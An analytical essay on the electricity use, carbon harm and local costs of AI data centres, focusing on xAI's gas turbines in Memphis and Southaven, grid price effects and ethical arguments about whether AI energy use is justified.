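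According to the IEA, video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. A task that used a thousand times Google's median would take 240 Wh. If 100 million people each gave an agent ten such tasks a day, the tasks would use about 88 TWh a year, which is 24 times the electricity in Spencer and Singh's calculation for a tenth as many requests. Agents can also keep working when no user is waiting, so human attention no longer limits their use.

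Training and research account for much of the rest. Spencer and Singh write that AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively" from training to inference. That doesn't describe OpenAI and Anthropic well, since research, training and internal use have taken about half of their compute or more. Spencer and Singh could still be right about the industry as a whole. Big technology companies run models inside search, advertising and recommendations, and much research is itself inference, such as running finished models to generate training data. But no company has published how it divides its electricity among these uses.

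### The rebound effect

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Google reported a 33-fold drop for its median prompt in the year to May 2025. Better chips explain only a little of this, since their performance per watt improves by 30 to 40% a year. Most of the drop comes from smaller models that do the same job and from software that runs models more efficiently, for example by processing many requests together.

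Yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. The rebound effect is one possible reason. When something becomes more efficient it usually becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and some of the expected saving disappears:

Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a new method halves the energy per task. If the number of tasks stays the same, total energy use falls by 50%. If the number of tasks grows by half, energy use falls by only 25%, so the rebound is 50%. If the number of tasks triples, energy use rises by 50% and the rebound is 200%. A rebound above 100%, where efficiency increases total consumption, is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

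The size of the rebound depends on how strongly people respond to price. If price falls in proportion to energy per task, total energy use rises whenever a 1% price cut increases the number of tasks by more than 1%. That seems likely for agents, which can take on almost unlimited work, and less likely for short questions, because people have a limited number to ask.

The price of AI doesn't always fall as much as its energy use, though. At $60 per MWh, a low price for large American users, electricity for 1 GW of IT capacity costs about $0.5 billion a year. Owning and running that capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year, so electricity is 6% of the total. Better cooling saves electricity but not chips, so it would hardly change the price of AI and should cause very little rebound. A method that does each task with a tenth of the chip time cuts nearly the whole cost and could cause a large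 rebound.

An existing fleet's maximum power depends on the chips installed. If customers or researchers are waiting for capacity, a more efficient model lets the same chips do more work, and the site draws about as much electricity as before. Efficiency reduces energy use mainly if it leads companies to buy fewer chips later.

There is little direct evidence on whether efficiency gains increase total use. Spencer and Singh describe the gains as "fuelling broader adoption" and name the Jevons paradox, but they show only that efficiency and total use rose together. Use would probably have grown even at constant prices, because the models improved and companies built them into more products. Measuring the effect of efficiency would require knowing how much people would have used AI if each task still took as much energy as a year earlier.

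Academic research hasn't filled the gap. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Only 11% of those 523 considered systemic effects, which include rebound, and fewer than 5% considered water. Overall, 82% described AI's environmental effects as positive, compared with 53% of those that looked at systemic effects. The main searches stopped at the end of 2024, so the review mostly predates the spread of agents.

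Rebound can also happen outside the data centre. The IEA gives the example of driverless cars, which might save fuel on each trip but draw passengers away from public transport. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will use more energy on everything else. Spencer and Singh estimate that this could raise world energy demand by 6 to 19 exajoules in 2035. Data centres would use about 4.3 exajoules that year in the IEA's central projection, so the extra demand from growth could be larger than the data centres' own use. The growth estimate is much less certain, because it depends on how far AI raises productivity.

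## Who bears the local costs

A data centre's carbon emissions affect everyone, but its exhaust, noise and demands on the grid fall mostly on people nearby. Assessing the effect on them means looking at their air quality, their electricity bills and whether they had any say. Protecting their air often conflicts with keeping their bills down. A developer that runs its own gas turbines puts less strain on the grid its neighbours pay for, but it burns the gas close to their homes.

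### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help form smog and fine particles. They also release formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. A large new source of such pollution normally needs an air permit before construction, and the dispute over the Colossus sites is about whether "temporary" turbines are exempt.

xAI started installing turbines at Colossus 1 soon after Memphis's chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024. That August the county health department had no permits on file, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the company's opponents. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines, but aerial photographs in April showed 35. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed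 more than 30 in operation.

xAI relied on an exemption that let it run turbines for 364 days without a permit, as The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reported. The company also said it would fit equipment to reduce emissions. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines, and xAI removed the others. Opponents appealed, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot in December, which left the exemption untested.

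Colossus 2 is in Memphis too, but the turbines that power it are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. In July 2025 that regulator told xAI it needed no permit because the turbines would stay on flatbed trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court, alleges that xAI installed 27 turbines there between 1 August and 18 December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.

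On 9 January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standards for new turbines. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the EPA said in the revision that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Mississippi kept its own interpretation. On 10 March it issued a permit for 41 turbines, when roughly 20 were already running (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

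Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* explains that the permit covers a different, permanent plant at the same site, so it does not retroactively approve the temporary turbines already there. The NAACP, represented by Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sued over those turbines on 14 April.

xAI went on adding turbines after the lawsuit. Court filings put the number at 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). It had reached 69 by the end of July, when the company agreed with the regulator to remove them all by 2027, as Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reported.

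### What the lawsuit alleges

The NAACP alleges that the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. No court has tested these estimates, and actual emissions would be lower if some of the turbines stood idle. A thermal image from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine turbines running, out of the 18 then on site.

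Under the federal programme at issue, a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit before construction and must use the best available pollution controls. The plant would fall below that threshold only if the plaintiffs' estimate of its potential nitrogen oxide emissions were almost seven times too high.

The complaint also alleges that only the 14 smallest turbines had selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Those 14 provided 182 MW of the 495 MW. The larger turbines used water injection, a weaker control, so if the complaint is right, more than 60% of the capacity ran without selective catalytic reduction.

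The plaintiffs' later figure is more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. That is about three times the original estimate. Most of the increase probably comes from added turbines, since there were about 2.6 times as many by then.

If the NAACP wins, the court could fine xAI up to $124,426 for each day of violation. A year at that rate would total about $45 million, close to what Anthropic pays SpaceX in rent each day under the May contracts. The court could count several violations at once, but a fine of this size would do little to discourage a company from starting early, and an order to switch off the turbines would hurt the company far more.

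### What the courts have decided

Mississippi's regulator says the temporary turbines comply with state rules. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that the data centre is vital to national security and that the federal government could end the case because the EPA enforces the Clean Air Act. Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused on 19 October to let it end it, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

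xAI had its own arguments for dismissal. It claimed that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and that the Clean Air Act's provision for lawsuits by citizens is unconstitutional. Brown rejected all three on 30 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan.

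That ruling goes against xAI's main defence, but it isn't a finding that the company broke the law. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Brown therefore interpreted the exemption without deciding how much the turbines pollute or what xAI might owe.

The regulator said it isn't a party to the case and the order doesn't bind it, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. It promised to bring its policies into line with the law once the litigation ends. Separately, the company told investors that it could be fined up to $6.1 million for allegedly building without stormwater permits, which would equal 244 days of violations at the maximum of $25,000 a day.

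Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* describes this as the regulator ruling in its own favour. The decision doesn't settle the federal case, which is about the temporary turbines.

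The federal case was still at a preliminary stage in early December. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government had asked the court for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case. When Brown ruled on 30 October, she had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut off while the case continued.

The turbines may be gone before the court cases end. SpaceXAI said it had shut down 11 of them by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). But the regulator let some of the others run for five months beyond their 12-month limit because the permanent plant was late. Neighbours can therefore live with "temporary" pollution for well over a year, without the controls that a permit would have required.

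### What has been measured in the air

Emission estimates alone can't show how much pollution people breathe, because that also depends on wind, distance and other sources of pollution. The most useful evidence would be readings from monitors downwind of the turbines, taken before and after the turbines started, compared with readings from similar places without turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, with peaks in late 2024. That average rise is modest, and traffic or weather could account for some of it. But increases close to xAI's turbines could have been much larger on particular days.

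Ozone readings are a poor guide to the turbines' effect because the area's ozone problem predates the Southaven plant. The complaint cites several years of monitoring that shows ozone above the federal limit in and around Memphis. New emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, are therefore more worrying there than in a place with clean air.

A newer, more alarming estimate comes from researchers who used a NASA satellite to estimate nitrogen oxide emissions from Southaven. They found that emissions since February 2026 had averaged about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates, according to a Daily Memphian report of 14 November that Myers summarises in *Study*.

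If the estimate is right, it shows how much dirtier the temporary turbines were than the plant that regulators approved. It doesn't show that the company exceeded its permit nineteenfold, because the permit is for the permanent turbines and the temporary ones were supplying the power. Satellite estimates also have to separate one plant's emissions from those of nearby traffic and industry.

The only evidence on health effects is a projection from one side of a legal dispute. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, a study it released in February found that fine particles would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage if xAI ran more than 40 turbines.

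In a separate class action, people in Southaven say that nearly constant noise from the turbines disrupts their sleep and has lowered the value of their homes. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night, according to the complaint. These are also allegations, but noise is easier to measure and trace to its source than a small change in regional air quality.

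### When a data centre raises other people's bills

A data centre that draws power from the grid can raise or lower other customers' electricity prices. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to maintain lines and substations however much electricity flows through them. A large new customer can share that cost, but may also require new equipment.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 TWh a year, and charges all customers the same rate. A data centre then asks for another 2.5 TWh a year.

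| What happens | Fixed costs a year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12.5 TWh | 8 cents |
| It needs large upgrades | $1.5 billion | 12.5 TWh | 12 cents |
| The utility upgrades, but it never arrives | $1.5 billion | 10 TWh | 15 cents |

The data centre lowers other people's bills if the upgrades cost less than $250 million a year, and raises them if they cost more. Existing customers fare worst if the upgrades are built and the data centre never opens.

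Past growth in electricity demand has often been good for customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that prices tended to rise less in the American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. But many grids had spare capacity in those years, and gigawatt-scale AI sites had hardly begun to open.

The PJM grid, which serves about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, shows what can happen when spare capacity runs short. PJM holds auctions to set what power plants are paid to be available during peak demand. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. For the year starting in June 2027 it was $333.44, and it would have been higher without a price cap.

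If its supplier passed on the full cost, a household that draws 2 kW at the peak would pay about $20 a month for capacity at the capped price, compared with less than $2 at the 2024 price. Data centres accounted for $23.1 billion, about half the total cost of three capacity auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, according to PJM's independent market monitor.

Some of that $23.1 billion comes from data centres that are forecast but not yet operating. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so customers can pay for an expected shortage even if the data centres open late or never. The shortage also depends on the slow pace of power plant construction, which data centre operators don't control. Even so, the auctions are good evidence that demand from data centres can raise bills far from any site.

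In Texas, large customers have asked for 474 GW of grid connections, more than five times the state's record peak demand, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. The head of the state's utility commission said that a significant share of this demand may never arrive. By September the grid operator, ERCOT, had provisionally approved 66.4 GW and was reviewing another 127.9 GW, according to Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*.

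### Making data centres pay

Some utilities now have tariffs that put more of this risk on the developer. A tariff that Ohio regulators approved in July 2025 requires new data centres above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many developers weren't sure enough of their projects to commit to paying for the power.

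A minimum payment only partly protects other customers. In the last row of the table, the missing data centre would have paid $300 million a year at the 12-cent rate. If its contract required it to pay 85% of that, the other customers' cost would fall from 15 cents to about 12.5. To bring their cost back to 10 cents, the developer would have to pay the full $500 million a year for the upgrades.

Texas tries to filter grid connection requests earlier. Its Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to show that they control a site, to pay most of the cost of necessary grid upgrades, and to accept disconnection in an emergency. A grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours, so a data centre that stops drawing power in those hours may need far less new equipment.

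Promises protect utility customers less than tariffs do. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Entergy, a utility in the South, has backed away from assurances that its customers wouldn't pay for the power infrastructure behind Meta's project in Louisiana. Technology companies made a broader promise at the White House in March 2026, to pay for the electricity their data centres use. At the event, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company would develop 1.2 GW of its own power as the main source for its supercomputer.

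That plan keeps costs off the grid but means more pollution in Southaven. By December, though, Colossus 2 also had a grid connection from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Musk said the connection would provide "almost a gigawatt" (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*), but the TVA did not confirm that figure or how much power was available immediately.

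The connection could let the company run fewer turbines, but it is also expected to support an expansion to 1.7 GW, so it may add to the gas power instead of replacing it. The TVA says the site's batteries will help keep the grid reliable and power affordable. Whether they do will depend on how much the site draws at peak times and on the terms of its contract.

### Whether the neighbours agreed

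People can consent to a project only if they learn about it while they can still refuse it. In Memphis, officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before the chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced the project, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. Residents were the first to notice the project's turbines.

Later hearings let people object but had little visible effect. Hundreds attended one on the Colossus 1 permit in April 2025, and every commenter opposed the permit. Hundreds also attended the Southaven hearing in February 2026, where nobody spoke in favour of xAI's operations. Mississippi approved the permit three weeks later. People who dislike a project are more likely to attend a hearing about it, so the turnout and comments are evidence of strong opposition but not of what most residents think.

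On 3 November 2026, American voters overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects and initiatives, Harress reports. Elections involve more people than hearings do, so these votes are better evidence of local opinion, though they may come disproportionately from places where opponents had already organised. Some local governments have acted too. Lordstown, Ohio, for example, has banned future data centres.

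The largest test of a pause was in Texas. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott effectively suspended new grid connections for data centres, and in September he ordered a halt to emissions permits and other approvals. He tied the September halt to an audit, for which ERCOT was collecting information on how data centres affect local communities. Its reports weren't due until 10 December, but the state's environmental agency resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, once ERCOT had gathered the data.

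The agency soon issued three air permits, Jagran reports, including one for the gas plant at SpaceX's Starbase campus. SpaceX had applied to run 35 turbines there with a capacity of 748 MW, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX veut construire un data center géant de 24 milliards de dollars*. Restarting air permits didn't by itself lift the suspension of grid connections. A state that allows new gas plants while restricting grid connections gives developers a reason to generate power onsite, which may help electricity customers but harm people who live near the turbines.

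The pause may return in a stricter form. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop all data-centre permits until Texas passes a law to protect residents. She takes office in January 2027, so developers with permits have a few weeks to start building first. A tougher policy could also move projects to other states. The head of ERock, which supplies generators, says Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia are ready to take them.

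Even a formal local vote may not represent the people affected. Starbase's commissioners were due to hold a public hearing on 9 December on tax breaks for SpaceX's campus, but Starbase is a company town that SpaceX employees voted to create in 2025, and the campus's pollution will spread beyond it. Similarly, Memphis officials welcomed a project whose turbines stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

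### What host communities receive

Data centres can bring in a lot of tax revenue because they contain expensive equipment and need few public services. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, has one of the world's largest concentrations of them and expected almost $900 million in data-centre taxes in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $2,000 per resident. But Loudoun built up this revenue over many years, and a community that gives a developer large tax breaks will collect less.

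xAI said in 2025 that it was paying millions in local taxes and creating hundreds of jobs in Memphis. The Independent also reported that the company was spending $35 million on a power substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the local utility. The substation at least partly serves xAI's own needs, so only some of that spending benefits the city. By recycling wastewater, the plant could reduce demand for drinking water for as long as it runs.

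Data centers usually create few permanent jobs for the size of the investment. UA.News reports that Oracle representatives promised 1,000 at Stargate Abilene, while the Texas Tribune estimated about 100. At Epoch AI's standard cost per megawatt, the 824 MW already running there represents about $31 billion of investment, or $31 million per job on Oracle's figure and $310 million on the Tribune's. Construction employs many more people, but only until the buildings are finished.

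The boom can also benefit landlords at their tenants' expense. Average rent in Abilene rose by nearly 50% in a year to about $2,600 a month, according to Zillow figures reported by UA.News. At that average, a tenant pays the landlord more than $800 a month extra, although the data centre may not be the only cause of the increase.

Citywide totals are therefore a poor guide to whether the people who bear the costs also get the benefits. Memphis has tried to direct benefits to them by reserving 25% of its tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the company's facilities. But a city fund in Tennessee is unlikely to help people in Southaven, Mississippi, where the turbines for Colossus 2 are. Southaven may earn its own revenue from the $20 billion data centre that SpaceXAI is building there, but its residents would then live near a data centre as well as the power plant.

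## Judging whether the energy use is justified

A town can tax the data centre it hosts, but most of the people harmed by the site's carbon emissions live elsewhere, and many aren't born yet. Satisfying local residents therefore isn't enough to justify the energy use. Disagreements over whether the harm to everyone else is justified are partly about values and partly about facts, so it helps to know which facts each argument depends on.

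### Carbon harm against revenue

One approach prices a site's emissions, usually at the social cost of carbon, and compares the total with what the site earns. EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) defines the social cost of carbon as the present value of the worldwide net damage from emitting a tonne of CO2 in a particular year.

"Present value" means that damage counts for less the later it happens, at a yearly percentage called the discount rate. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at a rate of 2%, and as $226 at 1.5%. Much of the damage from CO2 comes late, so the choice of rate greatly changes the result. For a tonne emitted in 2025, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives $130 at 2.5%, $210 at 2% and $360 at 1.5%.

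Researchers disagree about much more than the discount rate. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on published estimates and used it to produce a distribution closer to experts' views on how the cost should be calculated. The mean was $283 per ton of CO2, and the middle 90% ran from $32 to $874.

A site with 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.2 and an average load of 80% uses about 8.4 TWh a year. Generating that electricity emits 2.7 million tonnes of CO2 if it comes from an average American grid, or 4.2 million if the site runs on its own gas turbines.

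The rent in Anthropic's May contracts with SpaceX is a useful guide to revenue. Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year for chips that need roughly 0.58 GW of IT power, or about $26 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Social cost per tonne | Yearly harm, average US grid | Yearly harm, onsite gas | Onsite gas harm as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 (Moore and colleagues, low end) | $0.09 billion | $0.14 billion | 0.5% |
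| $130 (EPA, 2.5% rate) | $0.35 billion | $0.55 billion | 2% |
| $210 (EPA, 2% rate) | $0.57 billion | $0.89 billion | 3% |
| $283 (Moore and colleagues, mean) | $0.76 billion | $1.2 billion | 5% |
| $360 (EPA, 1.5% rate) | $0.97 billion | $1.5 billion | 6% |
| $874 (Moore and colleagues, high end) | $2.4 billion | $3.7 billion | 14% |

The EPA's prices are in 2020 dollars, so its rows would be roughly a quarter higher in today's money. The table leaves out methane leaks, chip manufacturing and local air pollution. Even so, the carbon harm is a small fraction of the rent in every row.

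The United States government no longer makes this comparison. President Trump ended its use of the social cost of carbon, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, and his administration claims that the measure is too uncertain. The estimates are uncertain, with the top of Moore and colleagues' range 27 times the bottom, but leaving the cost out treats it as zero, which is below that whole range.

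### Why a small ratio doesn't settle the matter

Profit is a better measure of a site's benefit to society than revenue, because the money spent on the site pays for labour, materials and power that could have gone to something else. Owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, on Epoch AI's figures. A site earning $26 billion a year has $17.5 billion left over, far more than the harm from its carbon. A site earning $9 billion has only $0.5 billion left, which is less than the $0.89 billion of carbon harm from onsite gas, even though that harm is only about 10% of its revenue.

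Profit is also an imperfect measure of benefit. It leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, which could be very large for a scientist whose work speeds up by months. It also includes money that a developer takes from a competitor, which makes nobody else better off. Research on AI's effects on people doesn't settle how large the gain is. Of the studies of human well-being that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 44% described AI's effects as positive and 46% as negative, and more than half were conceptual rather than based on data. The studies tended to predict gains in income and health and losses in equality and employment.

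The price also depends on whose harm is included and how that harm is valued. The EPA values lives by what people would pay to protect them. Suppose a rich person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and a poor person would pay $100. The method values the rich person's life at $10 million and the poor person's at $1 million. The philosopher John Broome objects to this in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024). He explains that the EPA defends its method with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. He considers that criterion long discredited and proposes counting healthy years of life instead, because a healthy year is worth roughly the same to anyone.

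Broome has also very tentatively estimated that an average American's emissions take six or seven years from other people's lives if the world responds weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately well. If those emissions are 16 tonnes a year for 80 years, a gigawatt site powered by gas would shorten lives by a total of about 1,700 to 22,000 years for each year it runs. This is the same harm as in the table, but it is much harder to dismiss when expressed in years of life than as 3% of revenue.

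Compensation matters because the people harmed aren't the ones who benefit. SpaceX receives the rent and Anthropic's customers get the service, while a farmer whose crops fail in 2070 gets neither. Someone who defends the site because it earns enough to pay for its harm should support charging it for that harm, for example through a carbon tax.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of avoiding the emissions. A developer deciding how to power a site should compare the harm with that cost, since it can often keep the benefit of the computing without the emissions. At $210 a tonne, electricity from onsite gas does about $106 of harm per MWh. If clean electricity costs less than $106 extra per MWh, the developer should buy it, however valuable the computing is. In a reply to a critic, Broome similarly argues that very few rich individuals have an excuse for their emissions, because each tonne does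 so much more harm than it would cost them to avoid.

Developers can answer that clean power would arrive too late. Delaying a gigawatt site by a year would lose $26 billion in rent at SpaceX's prices, while running it on gas for a year would cause less than $1 billion of carbon harm. This is a serious argument for using gas, but only until clean power is available.

### The energy AI could save

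AI may also reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That would be about three times what data centres are expected to use that year.

The estimate holds only if barriers to wider use are overcome, and more data centres wouldn't remove most of them. Energy companies told the IEA that their largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. They also lack data, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Many of the uses, such as adjusting a factory's heating or monitoring a power line for faults, probably need far less computing than a frontier model. A developer that wants credit for these savings should show that its own site makes them possible.

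Research that seems to support the optimistic view has a similar weakness. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that 92% of studies of particular applications described AI's environmental effects as positive. But many of those studies are about tools designed to help the environment, so they reveal little about a fleet used mostly to write code and answer questions. Extra economic growth from AI could also cancel the savings, since the IEA estimates that this growth would require a similar amount of energy.

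### The argument that AI's share is small

Another defence of the energy use is that AI takes little of the world's energy, whatever its benefits. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, argued in *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?* (2024) that data centres would add less to electricity demand than many headlines suggested. Andy Masley argued in *Why using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* (2025) that people who worry about their chatbot use would do more good by changing larger parts of their lives.

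The worldwide figures support them. In the IEA's central projection, data centres of all kinds cause about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035. Their share would stay under 3% even if they used as much electricity as in the IEA's highest case, with the same emissions per kWh.

A small share of global emissions can't show that a source's emissions are harmless or justified. If fifty sources each produced 2% of the world's emissions, the same argument would excuse all of them. Shares are more useful for deciding where to put limited effort. Halving a source that causes 2% of emissions does less good than cutting a tenth from one that causes 20%, so a campaigner who has to choose between the two should probably take Ritchie and Masley's advice. A regulator deciding on a permit for a data centre doesn't face that choice, because she can refuse the gas turbines without neglecting cement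 or cars.

Critics also point out that the IEA expects emissions from data centres to double by 2035, while most countries' climate plans require total emissions to fall. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and has promised to halve that within ten years. A gigawatt site on gas adds 4.2 million tonnes, so everyone else has to cut 54.2 million instead of 50 million. If the law enforces the limit, the site doesn't raise total emissions, but critics can call it unfair to those who have to make the extra cuts. Without an enforced limit, the extra emissions probably go into the atmosphere, and critics can object to the climate damage.

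A worldwide average is also a poor guide to the effects on a single grid. The IEA expects data centres to use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but their demand is already affecting some local grids. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, gives the example of London, where a shortage of grid capacity has been associated with delays to new housing in areas where data centres compete for power. Ireland's regulator adopted a special policy on connecting data centres because their demand was affecting the security of the grid. In Georgia, utility planners have linked data centre growth to keeping coal and gas capacity available.

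On the evidence so far, the small-share argument is a good response to claims that AI is a leading cause of climate change, but it doesn't justify the energy use of a particular site.

### One person's prompts

Masley's argument is about individual users, and philosophers have debated a similar case for two decades. *It's Not My Fault* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2005) gives the example of a man who takes a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive just for fun. Climate change would happen without his drive, and his drive wouldn't be enough to cause it. Nobody could trace a flood or a heatwave to it. Sinnott-Armstrong considered a range of moral principles and concluded that none shows that individuals are obliged to reduce their emissions. He thought governments had the duty to act and individuals should press them to do it.

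Broome replies that people who act under uncertainty should consider the harm they can expect to do on average. *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”* (Bakshi, 2023) sets out the argument before criticising it. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a Sunday drive will change where and when typhoons form several decades later, killing some people who would have lived and sparing others who would have died. The driver can't know whether the result will be good or bad overall, but more CO2 makes bad outcomes slightly more likely, and the social cost of carbon measures the average harm.

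Kabir Bakshi objects that Broome's reasoning would also require people to skip a breath whenever they could do so without discomfort, because breathing emits CO2. Broome has a better answer than Bakshi allows. The carbon people breathe out came from plants, which had recently taken it from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total over time, while burning petrol and gas releases carbon that would have stayed underground. Broome's theory can take this difference into account because the difference affects how much harm to expect.

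Bakshi also objects that staying at home changes the weather too, so by the same reasoning it does expected harm. This seems to overlook that only the drive adds to warming, although both choices change future storms at random.

Sending a prompt, like taking a very short drive, emits a little CO2. At Google's median figure for energy per prompt, ten prompts a day use about 0.9 kWh a year, which causes about 0.28 kg of CO2 on an average American grid. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, these emissions create no obligation to avoid them, and emissions a thousand times higher wouldn't either. On Broome's view, they do about 6 cents of expected harm a year at the EPA's price for CO2. By his estimates of years of life lost, a year of these prompts shortens other people's lives by 3 to 45 seconds in total. That is a reason to avoid a pointless prompt, but the benefit of nearly any useful one would outweigh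 the harm.

The result is different for someone who gives an AI agent ten heavy tasks a day. If each task uses a thousand times as much energy, the harm is about $59 a year and between one and 12 hours of life. Broome thinks people have a duty to offset their emissions, and someone who agrees would have emissions worth offsetting.

Per-prompt figures also leave out the training, research and new sites that a subscription helps to fund. Suppose that every dollar of AI revenue comes with the same carbon harm as a dollar of rent from the gas-powered site in the table, about 3.4 cents. A $20 monthly subscription would then account for about $8 of harm a year, which is over a hundred times the harm from ten prompts a day but still small next to the harm from driving or flying. The subscription figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to subscribe, while the per-prompt figure fits the decision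 to send another prompt.

Broome's reply also depends on users' restraint having some effect. Providers add chips in large batches, so most prompts change nothing, but one in many millions might lead a provider to order another rack. If nobody knows which one, each prompt's expected effect is its share of the rack. But when chips are scarce and customers are waiting, as they were at Anthropic in early 2026, one user's restraint frees capacity for the next in line. Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, argues against Broome that nobody is required to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. Giving up a useful tool while others queue for it could be both. In the longer run, though, lower demand would lead providers to build less, so the futility is probably temporary.

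None of this excuses the companies because, as Bakshi notes, even people who deny that small emissions are wrong accept that enormous ones are. A developer whose turbines release 4 million tonnes a year can't say that its emissions make no difference, as a user can say of her prompt.

### Costs for people with little say

A site could be unjust even if its benefits exceed its harms. Marciniak describes conflicts over water in Santiago, Chile, where residents with little influence over the decision may bear the burdens of digital services used around the world. A Chilean environmental court required the assessment of one data-centre project there, at Cerrillos, to consider the effects of climate. The turbines near Memphis are open to the same complaint, that residents bear the burdens but have little say in decisions about the site.

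Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, divide the problem into three parts: distribution (who gets the burdens and benefits), participation (who has a voice in the decision) and recognition (whose knowledge and testimony count). The distinction is useful because money can fix only distribution. A county that pays every household near a site $2,000 a year may have dealt with distribution, but if officials agreed to the project in secret, residents still had no say.

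The best reply is that all infrastructure has this problem. People near airports, ports and wind farms also bear burdens for the benefit of others, and if every neighbourhood had a veto, nobody could build anything. Marciniak accepts part of this, and doesn't claim that households have an unconditional right to electricity ahead of industry or that large companies violate anyone's rights by being large. But he argues that it is reasonable to require operators who use scarce power or water to disclose what they use, help pay for infrastructure, reduce their demand when the grid needs it, and show that the environmental benefits they claim would not have happened anyway.

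These conditions seem fair, and they cost little compared with a site's revenue. A developer earning $26 billion a year can afford to clean its exhaust, and one that says it can't is putting other spending first.

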